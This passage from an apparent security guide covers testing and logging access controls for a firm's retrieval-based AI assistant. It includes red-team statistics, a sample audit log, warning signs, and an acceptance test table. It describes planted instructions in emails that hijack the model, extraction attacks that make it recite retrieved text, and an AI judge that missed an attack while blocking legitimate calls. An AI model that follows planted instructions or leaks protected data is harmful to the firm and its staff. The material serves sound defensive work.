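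Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate at this standard takes 299 clean trials, and adds that the test inputs must represent those the system will meet in use. They won't represent an attacker's inputs. The upper limit applies to the average failure rate across the kind of question in the test, whereas an attacker searches for one question that fails and repeats it. If one contract folder in 100 has a wrong label, random probes find it about 1% of the time, but someone who knows about that folder succeeds every time. Even without that knowledge, if one question in 1,000 leaks, a program that tries 1,000 overnight has a 63% chance of finding a leak.

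Kaur also points out that a clean result means more if the same probes would have exposed leaks in a faulty system. The tester can check this by switching off the permission filter in the test copy. Nearly every probe should then produce a leak, as in Arceo and Narsing's unfiltered runs. The tester can then introduce smaller faults, such as deleting the rule for one folder. Test software also has bugs. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports four defects, three of which led to exaggerated risk or the wrong explanation for lost usefulness.

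The filter applies a fixed rule, so the firm can check it for every user and chunk instead of sampling. Test results for the screen and the model will always be estimates, because the firm can't list every wording of an attack.

### What to log

Each search should leave a record from which someone can later work out what happened and why. An entry for the new lawyer might be:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T09:14:22Z",
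  "user": "u-2093",
  "service_account": "search-contracts",
  "collections_requested": ["contracts", "payroll"],
  "collections_searched": ["contracts"],
  "filter": "allowedGroups contains g-17",
  "policy_version": "2026-12-01.3",
  "question_hash": "9c1e07...",
  "chunks_returned": ["c-40117", "c-40122"],
  "chunks_removed": [{"id": "c-40391", "by": "live check"}]
}
```

The log records the requested collections because a request for payroll data during a contract question may mean the model is following a planted instruction. It records the policy version so that an investigator can apply the rules in force on the day of the request. The list of removed chunks covers only the checks that run after the search. A filter inside the search keeps forbidden chunks out of the results, so for that step the log can record only which filter ran.

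*Brain API* (2026) lists six questions that an auditor might ask about a decision. An auditor could answer only two of them from an ordinary log of requests and verdicts, which doesn't show, for example, what else the system had considered. With a fuller record, an auditor could answer all six, though the comparison used the paper's own system.

The log must not duplicate the payroll data. *Burn-After-Use* treats leakage through shared logs as a separate risk with its own rate. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, instead of the text. A plain hash is weak protection for a short question or a salary, because a thief can hash likely guesses until one matches. The firm should therefore use a keyed hash and store the key separately from the log.

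Even the IDs of removed chunks are sensitive, because they could show that a question about Heron matched a closed folder. Only the security team should be able to read them, and they shouldn't contain file names. Debugging logs and crash reports need the same precautions. Searching all the logs for the planted markers is a quick way to find text that shouldn't be there.

*PerceptFence* (2026) links log entries with a chain of hashes, so a program can detect whether an intruder has changed or reordered them. The chain doesn't show whether someone has deleted the latest entries or emptied the log. To detect that, the server can send the newest hash and the number of entries to a separate system every few minutes.

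### Warning signs in operation

| Sign | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted users get empty results | The filter runs too late or misses nested groups | Compare with an exact search of the permitted chunks |
| The live permission check removes many more chunks than usual | The index holds old permissions | Check when ingestion last ran |
| The screen removes many more chunks than usual | An attack, or a new version of the screen | Group the removed items by sender |
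| Removals drop to zero | A check has stopped running | Send a chunk that it should remove |
| A search has no filter | A bug, or a call that bypassed the server's checks | Block the search |
| An ordinary user retrieves a marked document | An access control has failed | Close the collection |
| A service account attempts forbidden actions | Stolen credentials, or a badly configured feature | Suspend the account |

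The filter field should never be blank. Even a search of the travel policy should record "all staff", so that a missing filter always means a fault. The other signs depend on knowing what is normal, and it takes a few weeks of ordinary use to learn that.

Markers can also help detect attempts to copy out documents that the user is allowed to read. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) adds random, meaningless tokens to the retrieved text. Normal answers don't need these tokens, so their appearance in an answer suggests that someone has got the model to recite its context. Copying could still go undetected if the model paraphrases the text.

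A firm might use a second model to judge which requests look suspicious. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* reports a test in which such a judge blocked 6% of an agent's legitimate calls and missed the only attack in 367 decisions. One attack is too few to measure how many a judge would catch, but that many false alarms would already be a burden. The paper recommends deciding how many false alarms are acceptable and setting the threshold to match.

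### Acceptance table for the example firm

The firm runs these tests before it opens payroll, the contracts or the mailbox to the assistant, and again after any change to the code, the policies or the database. The firm sets its own pass marks. The tests include recall because controls can also fail by refusing too much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends counting false denials alongside the attacks a system prevents.

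| Test | Amount | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission matrix | 40 pairs and the awkward cases | Every result matches the owner's answer | Keep the source closed |
| Stored against live permissions | 5 users × 50,000 chunks | No chunk open to a user whom the source refuses | Correct the labels and ingest again |
| Marked documents, direct search | 3,000 varied questions | No ordinary user gets one; the test account finds them all | Keep every source closed |
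| Marked documents, through the assistant | 300 questions | No marker in a context, answer or cache | Keep every source closed |
| The same probes with the filter off, in the test copy | 300 questions | At least 95% leak | Write better probes |
| Forbidden actions | Every service account | The access policy refuses them all | Narrow the policy |
| Time to revocation | 10 trials per source | Slowest trial under 2 minutes for payroll and contracts, 24 hours for the rest | Add a live check or shorten the tokens |
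| Recall for permitted users | 50 questions per kind of user | At least 95% of what an exact search finds | Change the index or the filter |
| Hostile emails | 100, by someone who knows the screen | No later search of payroll or contracts succeeds; exposure and hijack rate on record | Keep the mailbox closed |
| Clean emails | 1,000 real messages | The screen removes no more than 10 | Adjust the threshold |
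| Log | Every search above | Complete entries with no document text | Fix the log before launch |
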